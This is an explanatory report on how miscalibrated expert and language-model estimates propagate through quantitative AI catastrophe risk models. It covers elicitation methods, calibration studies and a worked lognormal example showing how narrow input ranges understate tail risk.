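# How miscalibrated judgments propagate through quantitative AI catastrophe risk models

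## Where expert judgment enters a quantitative AI risk model

A quantitative AI catastrophe risk model estimates how likely an AI system is to contribute to a very large harm, and how severe that harm would be. Examples include a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, an epidemic that someone starts with AI help, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Modelers break the event into steps, put a number on each step and combine the numbers. The approach comes from engineering, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the nuclear industry has used it since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Reactor engineers can count failed valves and pumps, but there are no AI catastrophes to count yet, so many of the numbers in an AI model are expert judgments or the outputs of language models used in place of experts.

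Expert judgments are miscalibrated when the experts' confidence does not match how often they are right. Typically, an expert gives a range that is too narrow. The model then multiplies that range with others like it, and the error passes into the final estimate.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Much of the field works from the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An analyst answers them with a list of scenarios (sᵢ), each with a probability (pᵢ) and a measure of damage (xᵢ). Risk is the whole set of these triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ). The US nuclear industry and its regulator use this as their working definition, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014).

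Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, yet few people would treat them as the same risk. The shorthand reduces a list of scenarios to their average damage. They preferred a risk curve, which shows the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. They also wanted the list to include a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, with its own probability.

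AI risk models usually give the triplets a more specific form. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has set out one of the most detailed versions and applied it to cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write the risk from deliberate misuse as a product of four factors:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

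The third factor is itself calculated from several probabilities. If an attack needs k steps, its probability of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each term is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If attackers have two alternative routes that succeed or fail independently, with success probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

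A ransomware gang attacking a small company must, among other things, run its code on the company's machines, gain administrator rights and collect files worth a ransom. SaferAI's best guesses for the chances of success at these three steps, without AI help, were 50%, 70% and 90%, which multiply to 31.5%. If there were no other steps, and 100 gangs each made ten attempts a year and caused $100,000 of damage per success (all invented figures), the estimated damage would be $31.5 million a year. Halving any one of these factors would halve the estimate.

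Murray and colleagues do the calculation once for attackers without AI, as a baseline, and again for attackers who have an AI system of a given ability, and they call the difference the uplift. They leave out Kaplan and Garrick's line for unforeseen scenarios. Their networks could include a "leak" term for routes outside the model, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

### Which inputs come from data

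*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the inputs of quantitative AI risk models into experimental data (such as benchmark scores), historical data (such as incident reports) and expert judgment. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

Historical data mainly informs the baseline. For crimes that already happen, analysts can read case studies and look up base rates, or how often an event has occurred in the past. Even then, the data is limited. For the code-execution step above, SaferAI's team had little more than a vendor's statistic on suspicious scripts and some figures, not specific to small companies, on how many companies run detection software. The team put the probability anywhere from 20% to 90% and warned that the source material was weak. So the baseline also depends partly on judgment, though analysts have some evidence to base it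 on.

Experiments measure what an AI system can do, not what happens once criminals have it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A benchmark score does not directly show how many more people will attempt an attack or how defenders will respond. Jackson and colleagues attribute this gap to evaluators designing tests to be reproducible and comparable under controlled conditions, whereas risk modelers need information about adaptive adversaries in messy settings. Modelers therefore ask experts to estimate what the tests do not measure.

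Estimates of uplift therefore rely on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues pick a task from a benchmark and ask an expert to suppose it is the hardest task a hypothetical AI system can reliably solve. They then ask, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop the malware in the scenario. They repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which gives a rough curve of probability against capability. One risk model can contain tens of such quantities and take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tries LLM estimators, which are large language models prompted to play an expert and supply the estimates.

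Estimates are harder to check for catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime. A flood modeler can check predictions against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the AI catastrophes that people want to model have not occurred, so there are no outcomes to test the estimates against. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years does put an upper bound on that risk, but it doesn't help much in estimating what a new AI system would change. Baselines may also get harder to observe over time, because as attackers quietly adopt AI, there are fewer examples of attacks without it.

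The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience with this problem. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) reserves elicitation for decisions where data are sparse, uncertain or open to conflicting interpretations. It states that elicitation does not replace data, and that analysts should collect data when they can. Those conditions for using elicitation apply to some inputs in reactor risk models, such as the frequency of large pipe breaks, but to nearly every input in a model of an AI-assisted pandemic.

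### From a question to an output distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group, then revise them, and the analysts combine the second round. For each quantity an expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
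2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Suppose an expert gives the code-execution step a low estimate of 20%, a high estimate of 90% and a best guess of 50%, and is 90% confident that the true value lies in that range. The analyst converts the ends of the range into percentiles, the values below which a given share of the distribution lies. If the remaining 10% of probability is split evenly between the two sides, 20% is the 5th percentile and 90% is the 95th. If the expert were only 80% confident, the same ends would be the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the distribution would be wider. Experts can therefore be overconfident by setting the ends too close together or by overstating their confidence in the range.

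Next the analyst fits a smooth distribution to the answers. For probabilities Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it will not in general pass exactly through a best guess and both ends, and the fit is a compromise. For counts and sums of money they use a relative of it, the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

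μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a minimum damage of $50,000, a most likely value of $100,000 and a maximum of $750,000, the mean is $200,000, twice the most likely value. Lowering the maximum to $450,000 reduces the mean to $150,000, even though the most likely value stays the same.

The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. In the ransomware example, one pass might draw 35%, 62% and 88% for the three steps. That gives a success probability of about 19% and, with the invented figures from before, $19 million of damage. The results of 10,000 such passes form the output distribution.

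Simulation weights each combination of inputs by its probability. Multiplying the low ends together and then the high ends is quicker but gives the wrong answer because it skips this weighting. The low ends of SaferAI's three ranges multiply to about 4% and the high ends to 77%. If each low end is a 5th percentile and the draws are independent, all three inputs will fall that low together in only about one in 8,000 passes.

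When there are several experts, Murray and colleagues pick one at random for each pass and take all the inputs from that person. The output is therefore a mixture of the experts' views of the risk and includes their disagreements.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

Interpreting the spread of that output distribution requires distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the ransomware gangs' true success rate were exactly 30%. Ten attempts a year would bring three successes on average, but some years would bring one and others five. This chance variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, would remain however much anyone learned about the gangs. Doubt over whether the true rate is 30% or 60% is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way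 to reduce it with more data or better models, so the classification depends on the modeling situation as much as on the world.

Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and developers cannot fully explain how their trained models work.

Kaplan and Garrick kept the two kinds apart by drawing a family of risk curves instead of one. Each curve shows how often damage would reach each level if the world were rerun many times. Nobody knows which curve is right, so the analyst spreads probability across them. For any level of damage, the analyst can then make a statement such as "we are 90% confident that damage this large occurs no more often than once in a thousand years". An analyst who is too sure of the inputs draws the curves too close together.

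All the randomness in Murray and colleagues' simulation is epistemic. The draws represent the experts' uncertainty about average rates and average damages, and the model leaves out variation from one year or one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore probably understates the risk where harm has a fat tail, meaning that rare events account for much of the total, and they advise modeling tail risks separately. Better-calibrated experts would not remove this problem, because the questions did not cover that variation.

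### Overprecision

People use "overconfidence" for several errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of them, using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five right when she got three has overestimated her performance. One who thinks she got the top score when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. If every student in a class of 100 is at least 90% sure she scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five, the class is overprecise.

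In a risk model, overprecision means giving a range or distribution narrower than one's knowledge warrants, whether or not its center is right. The model's input is then a compressed distribution. Overestimation roughly corresponds to a biased center, a best guess that is systematically too high or too low. An analyst corrects a biased center by shifting the distribution and a compressed distribution by widening it. Overplacement doesn't correspond to any input in the formula. An expert who thinks she is better than her colleagues may be slower to revise her estimate after a discussion, but the estimate could still be sound.

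A small test by SaferAI incidentally shows that two estimates can have similar centers but very different widths. To find out whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the team altered some of its own estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. For the code-execution step, it replaced a best guess of 50% and a range of 20% to 90% with a best guess of 85% and a range of 60% to 95%. The expert thought the altered figures were a little high and suggested a best guess of 60% and a range of 40% to 80%. His best guess was close to the original, but his range was 40 percentage points wide, compared with 70 in the original. Either width might be appropriate, and there is no way to tell which from a single quantity that nobody can observe.

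Calibration can only be judged over many ranges. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, so a calibrated set of 90% ranges has 90% coverage. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Even ranges of a sensible width can have low coverage if their centers are all off in the same direction, so low coverage alone does not prove that the ranges are too narrow.

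Moore and Healy warn that in many older experiments, being too sure of an answer cannot be distinguished from overrating one's own performance, because participants choose between two answers and say how sure they are of their choice. Studies in which people give numerical ranges are more relevant to risk models, since experts give ranges for those models too.

### The figures that users read

Users of a risk model mostly read one of three figures from its output distribution. The mean is the average of all the simulated results, and it suits comparisons of expected cost. An upper percentile, often the 95th, is a pessimistic but not extreme value. Out of 10,000 results, 500 are above the 95th percentile. The exceedance probability is the probability that harm is greater than a given amount, such as $1 billion, and the analyst calculates it as the share of results above that amount. Jackson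 and colleagues give an exceedance probability as an example of what decision-makers need, because it can be compared with a limit on tolerable harm.

Compressed inputs affect the mean, the 95th percentile and the exceedance probability differently. The mean may hardly change if an input is narrowed equally on both sides, but it falls if the missing part is a long upper end, as in the PERT example. The 95th percentile moves toward the center. The exceedance probability for a distant threshold depends almost entirely on the tail, where very large harms lie, so it can shrink to nearly zero while the mean still looks reasonable.

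Developers also draw on such figures in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case is not itself meant to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is, so Jackson and colleagues propose using risk models to supply those estimates as part of its evidence.

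## How far human experts and language models overstate their precision

Researchers measure overprecision by asking for ranges on quantities whose true values they can look up, such as city populations, exchange rates or the reliability of a space system. In most studies, when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, about half of the ranges miss it. Language models' ranges have missed between a fifth and nine-tenths of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the confidence level researchers asked for.

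### Students and almanac questions

Alpert and Raiffa ran the classic experiment in 1969. Business students answered almanac questions by giving a middle range, which should contain the true value half the time, and a much wider outer range. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, tabulated the results for the NRC. The middle ranges contained only 33% of the true values. For the outer range, each group of students had different instructions:

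| Outer range the students gave | Expected misses | Observed misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 99th percentile | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st to 99.9th percentile | 0.2% | 40% |
| Lowest to highest possible value | about 0% | 47% |
| Astonishingly low to astonishingly high value | about 0% | 38% |

The second group's ranges should have missed the true value a tenth as often as the first group's, but they missed it nearly as often. Students hardly changed the ends of their ranges when asked for more extreme ones.

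Feedback helped somewhat. In groups that saw their results after ten questions, the share of misses fell from 34% to 19%. Alpert and Raiffa did not think it was enough to tell people to spread out their ranges, because the error varied too much from question to question and from person to person (quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, 2025).

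Later experiments also found that people's ranges are too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time.

### Whether expertise helps

Most of these studies ask students about unfamiliar topics, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. To test whether people do better in their own field, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group acted as experts on one half and novices on the other. The researchers asked everyone for 90% ranges and told them to expect about four misses.

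On average they missed about 24. When the answer was a percentage, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it was an amount, such as enrollment, experts did slightly better, with 43% against novices' 36%.

The experts did know more than the novices, since the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth on both kinds of question. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, so their ranges contained the truth only slightly more often. If an expert's typical error is half a novice's and her range is half as wide, her range is more informative but will miss just as often, so her "90%" is no more reliable.

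People who use expert estimates don't expect this. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. These students expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander similarly warn that using experts in safety analysis, and combining several of them, makes people more confident in the result but doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate.

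The IT professionals did not estimate such quantities for a living, but people who do are often no better. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals whose 90% and 95% ranges contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. In another study, currency experts' 90% ranges for exchange rates a day and a week ahead did no better than those of well-informed novices. Auditors are an exception, since their 98% ranges for account balances contained 93% of the true values. However, the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so their auditing experience may not explain the result.

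The best-calibrated experts are weather forecasters. In a set of 17,514 rain forecasts from Chicago that Winkler and colleagues describe, the share of occasions on which it rained was very close to the forecast probability at every level. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day, have good data, soon find out whether they were right and are rewarded for accuracy. Without those conditions, their calibration can disappear. When another researcher asked forecasters for distributions of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, 30% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges, about what one would expect from students answering almanac questions.

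### Professional panels

The largest record of expert ranges comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. He and his colleagues have run panels on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease, usually for a client with a decision to make. Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities the client needs and for seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) covers 45 panels with 521 experts and more than 67,000 elicited distributions. By the time of *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), there were 107 panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 seed questions each. This record is the evidence on human calibration that most closely resembles an elicitation for an AI risk model.

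Winkler and colleagues report how often experts' 90% ranges missed the true value in some early panels. Ten space experts each gave ranges for eight reliability figures, and 35 of the 80 ranges missed, where a calibrated group would have missed with eight. In two panels on how pollutants spread through the air and settle, 27% of the true values fell outside the ranges. A few very overconfident scientists accounted for much of that, and the panelists had little training in giving probabilities. Three of the four experts on how pollutants settle were well calibrated.

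Professionals answering in their own field can do better than the laboratory studies suggest, but not reliably. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyzed about 5,000 of the 90% ranges in Cooke's data and found that overconfidence differed significantly across studies, experts and questions. Because of this variation, no single factor for widening the ranges would suit every panel.

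Experts on the same panel can differ widely in calibration. In one panel, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts forecast 16 office-rent figures for Dutch cities. The best expert had a Cooke's calibration score of 0.33 and the worst 0.00006, where the score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance.

Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the differences between experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested this on 49 panels with 530 experts by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. If only luck separated the experts, the shuffled panels would look like the real ones, but they did not. The probability of chance producing the real differences was around one in a million or less.

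Lin and Wang, however, found in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* that differences between experts were smaller than differences between questions, and smaller than chance variation in the true values, so picking out the better experts might not help much. The differences between experts may still be real, but small compared with the noise. But Cooke also reports, from 40 of the larger panels, that whether a range caught the truth depended more on the expert than on the question. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and Wang's finding, so how much individual experts matter is still unsettled.

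Coverage measures how often experts miss but not by how much. In the same 40 panels, Cooke calculated the percentage error of 10,189 best estimates (the experts' 50th percentiles). The errors were so fat-tailed that their average never stabilized as he added more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, again finds very fat-tailed errors in expert forecasts. Percentage error is lopsided, though, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. All of the enormous errors are therefore overestimates.

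In work summarized by Winkler and colleagues, Mosleh and colleagues compared experts' repair-time estimates for nuclear reactor PRAs with plants' operating records. The experts estimated the means fairly well, coming within a factor of four of the recorded mean in 11 of 12 cases, but they consistently underestimated how much repair times varied from one plant or component to another.

### Language models

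Language models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made up of order-of-magnitude puzzles from a science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The main models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, all small and cheap. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. As with Alpert and Raiffa's students, the confidence level requested made little difference.

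Larger and newer models did worse still on a different set of questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as salaries, rates of high blood pressure, and the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Among the eleven, larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve coverage.

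Overprecision explains only part of that shortfall. On one set of US health questions, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%, so many ranges were centered too low to include the right answer. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. One sample prompt uses the term "95% confidence interval", which statisticians use for the sampling error of a survey. A model that read the term that way would give a narrow range even if it was very unsure of the answer.

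Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested something closer to the work of an LLM estimator. They gave eleven models 1,000 forecasting questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, along with a searchable archive of earlier news. The models gave 90% ranges, with these results:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
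| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (the lowest) | 61.5% |

These figures are better than those usually found for people, although the people in those studies answered different questions and generally had no archive to search. Newer models also tended to do better than older ones from the same company. Stronger models have come out since, so the numbers are out of date, and the trend suggests current models would do somewhat better.

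Coverage fell as the quantities got bigger. Most models had more than 80% coverage when the true value was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000, where several were below 50%. The gap between stated confidence and actual coverage also grew as the researchers asked for more confidence. Both findings are problems for risk modeling, where damage can run to billions of dollars and the upper percentiles matter most.

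Both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% ranges contained the true value for about 43% of the population statistics. Its 90% ranges did so for 65% to 73% of the news forecasts, and longer reasoning produced the higher figure. The same language model can therefore look badly or only moderately miscalibrated depending on the questions, so a risk modeler can't take a coverage figure from one subject and apply it to another.

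*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time, though the study also found an exception to this overconfidence.

In LifeEval, one of the six sets, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given their sex and an age they have already reached. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculate the actual probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34% and the actual probability was about 10%. For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and an actual probability of 92%.

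Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. This doesn't show that reasoning models would choose ranges of the right width, because the researchers set the width in LifeEval.

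### Forecasts about AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts estimated catastrophic risks between June and October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, summarized the answers about AI. The median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. For human extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, 200 times higher.

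Coverage can't yet be measured for these forecasts, because the earliest deadline is 2030 and the forecasters gave single probabilities, not ranges. Even after the deadlines pass, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 2% or 12% was the better estimate. The gap between the groups shows that a modeler who enters either median as a fixed number leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

When the teams wrote up their arguments, some pointed out that recent AI progress had been faster than predicted. Others cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI as a reason to doubt that it would arrive soon. These arguments give only a hint about which way forecasts have erred, because they are debating points rather than scored results. If past forecasts did predict slower progress than occurred, their central estimates were biased, and wider ranges would only partly fix that.

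Since nobody could check the answers for distant years, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. Forecasters who scored well gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the median estimate of catastrophe risk by 2100 was 12% overall and 3% in the top-scoring fifth, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and that nobody knows whether the score tracks long-range accuracy. Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, which is another reason not to assume that people who are good at predicting the consensus are also good at predicting events.

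### Why ranges come out too narrow

According to *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, no single robust theory accounts for overconfidence. One common explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise analysts to ask for extreme values before middle ones. But they describe an experiment by Selvidge in which people were better calibrated when they gave the middle values first, the opposite of what anchoring would suggest.

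People may also look mainly for reasons they are right. When Koriat and colleagues asked people to list reasons for and against their answers, calibration improved, and nearly all of the improvement came from the reasons against.

McKenzie and colleagues discuss a social explanation, that people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. Suppose one person estimates that a house will sell for between $480,000 and $520,000, another says between $200,000 and $800,000, and it sells for $525,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many people would still prefer the first. An expert who feels the same way may give a narrower range than she believes is right, because a range like 1% to 95% seems unhelpful.

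For language models, Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a full distribution for the answer, but each time someone asks, it works from a random slice containing only a share β of the probability and treats that slice as the whole. If the full distribution is itself calibrated, a range with stated confidence c contains the truth with probability

coverage = c × β

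With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of about 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual 63%, 59% and 64%. Under the formula, coverage can never exceed β, which explains why asking for near-certainty doesn't help. The formula also fits Alpert and Raiffa's students fairly well. With β = 0.6, it predicts 30%, 59% and 60% for their 50%, 98% and 99.8% ranges, compared with actual figures of 33%, 54% and 60%. But a good fit doesn't prove that people or models work this way, and Epstein and colleagues present the tunnel as an assumption.

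Part of this overprecision may come from how researchers ask the question. In an experiment by Seaver and colleagues, 34% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when people named the ends of the range themselves, but only 5% did when they gave probabilities for values the researchers had chosen. Winkler and colleagues warn that the chosen values may have revealed roughly where the answers were. A study of temperature forecasts found the reverse pattern, with forecasters who named the values doing very well and those who gave probabilities for fixed intervals doing rather poorly. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people were more certain of their judgments than younger people when they assigned probabilities, but not when they gave percentiles or confidence intervals.

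Question format affects language models too. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer. At the 90% level, these ranges had 85% coverage, compared with 63% for the ranges the model stated. So the stated ranges left out some of the uncertainty in the model's own probabilities. In the news forecasts, GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt specified 90% ranges and 68% when the prompt didn't specify a level.

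The objection is a good reason not to treat overprecision as a fixed trait. It is less reassuring for a modeler, whose inputs contain the errors of whatever format was used to elicit them. In Murray and colleagues' elicitation, experts choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it. None of the studies above used quite that procedure, so its coverage may be higher or lower than the figures they report.

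### Unprecedented events

People who estimate the risks of AI catastrophes lack the conditions that make weather forecasters good. Winkler and colleagues noted in 1992 that many judgments in risk analysis are one-offs on which experts get no feedback. People and language models also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, so when a task gets harder, accuracy falls a lot but confidence falls only a little. Estimating how much an AI system would help someone start an epidemic is presumably harder than estimating next year's office rents.

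These studies don't justify using any of their numbers as a correction in an AI risk model. Cooke and Goossens report that experts' performance on almanac questions does not predict their performance in their own field. The seed questions in Cooke's panels are more relevant, but they are all about quantities that someone eventually measured. Experts might be more careful about unmeasured quantities, or less careful because nobody can show they were wrong.

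For some inputs, it isn't clear what value a range should contain. The damage from a cyberattack is a definite amount, and so is the share of attempts that succeed over many attacks, but a one-time event has no such share. Winkler and colleagues argue that there is no "true" probability of a serious accident at a particular plant. If an expert puts the chance of a single unprecedented catastrophe at between 1% and 5%, no one can check that range, even afterward. Modelers can partly avoid this problem by asking about quantities that someone could in principle observe, such as how many of 100 similar groups would succeed.

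Low coverage also doesn't show whether the true values fall above or below the stated ranges. Experts' largest percentage errors in Cooke's data were overestimates, while language models guessed too low on the health questions. The coverage results are therefore a reason to widen the input ranges of an AI risk model, but not to raise or lower its best guesses.

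## How narrow inputs shrink the tail of the result

When a model multiplies estimates whose ranges are too narrow, the median of the result may be exactly right while the 95th percentile is too low by a factor of 20 and the chance of an extreme result by a factor of several hundred. If the estimates are probabilities, the average may also be right. Models of cybercrime multiply estimates in this way, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same approach for biological attacks, with a separate distribution for the uplift at each stage.

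### A product of uncertain factors

Experts can often estimate a positive quantity, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, only to within some factor. For example, an expert might say that there are about 100 attackers but that the true number could be three times higher or lower. Analysts often describe such a quantity with a lognormal distribution, in which the quantity's logarithm is normally distributed. The distribution is defined by its median, m, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, which measures its width. Murray and colleagues instead use bounded distributions, which have shorter tails, but the lognormal makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

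On a normal curve, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. So if an expert's 90% range runs from m/k to m × k, the width is

σ = ln k / 1.645

Now suppose the result Y is the product of n independent lognormal factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of independent normal quantities is also normal. Its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the separate variances:

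σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

Y is therefore lognormal too, and four formulas describe it:

- median: M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ
- mean: M × exp(σ²/2)
- 95th percentile: M × exp(1.645σ)
- probability that Y exceeds K: 1 − Φ(ln(K/M)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The width σ appears in every formula except the one for the median. The mean is higher than the median because a value ten times the median raises the mean far more than a value one-tenth of the median lowers it.

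When factors are independent, high draws of some partly cancel low draws of others. Their variances add, so four equally uncertain factors have a combined standard deviation only twice that of a single factor.

### An example with four factors

Suppose a model multiplies four independent, lognormally distributed factors, and experts give each one a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median. On the log scale, each factor then has a standard deviation of σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668 and a variance of 0.446. The four variances add up to 1.784, so the product has σ = 1.336. Its 95th percentile is exp(1.645 × 1.336) = 9 times its median, and its mean is exp(1.784/2) = 2.4 times its median. A value 100 times the median is ln 100 / 1.336 = 3.45 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and the product has about a 0.03% chance of exceeding it.

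But suppose these ranges contain the truth only half the time, as in many of the studies of human experts. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring warn of an error of this size. Experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles, they write, tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. The middle half of a normal curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its center, so each factor's true σ would be ln 3 / 0.674 = 1.629. The variances would add up to 10.61, giving the product a σ of 3.258.

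| Feature of the product | Ranges hold the truth 90% of the time | Ranges hold the truth 50% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 2.5 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 95th percentile | 9 | 212 | 24 |
| 99th percentile | 22 | 1,955 | 87 |
| Mean | 2.4 | about 200 | 83 |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 4.2% | 24% | 5.7 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 0.03% | 7.9% | about 280 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | 0.00001% | 1.7% | about 150,000 |

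All values except the chances and ratios are multiples of the median. If the median harm were $10 million a year, the experts' ranges would imply a chance of about 1 in 3,500 that the harm exceeds $1 billion, while the wider distributions would imply a chance of about 1 in 13.

The model's 95th percentile, 9 times the median, is really the 75th. The product's stated 90% range, from one-ninth of the median to 9 times the median, therefore contains the true value only 50% of the time, the same as the input ranges. High and low draws partly cancel when the inputs are multiplied, but multiplying doesn't correct a shared tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

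A single overly narrow input range can cause much of the error in the tail. If three of the four ranges had the coverage the experts claimed and only the fourth had 50% coverage, the 95th percentile would be 27 times the median instead of 9 times. The chance of exceeding 100 times the median would be 1.1% instead of 0.03%.

Multiplying the upper ends of the input ranges gives 81 times the median here. That overstates the 95th percentile when the ranges are calibrated, but if they contain the true value only 50% of the time, the 95th percentile is 212 times the median. Analysts therefore cannot rely on this shortcut as a margin of safety.

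### Why the error grows toward the tail

Any percentile of the product equals M × exp(zσ), where z is the number of standard deviations between that percentile and the median. At the median z is zero, so σ has no effect. If the analyst's σ is too small by an amount d, each percentile above the median is too low by a factor of exp(z × d), which grows exponentially with z. In the example d is 1.92, which gives a factor of 3.7 at the 75th percentile (z = 0.674) and 24 at the 95th (z = 1.645).

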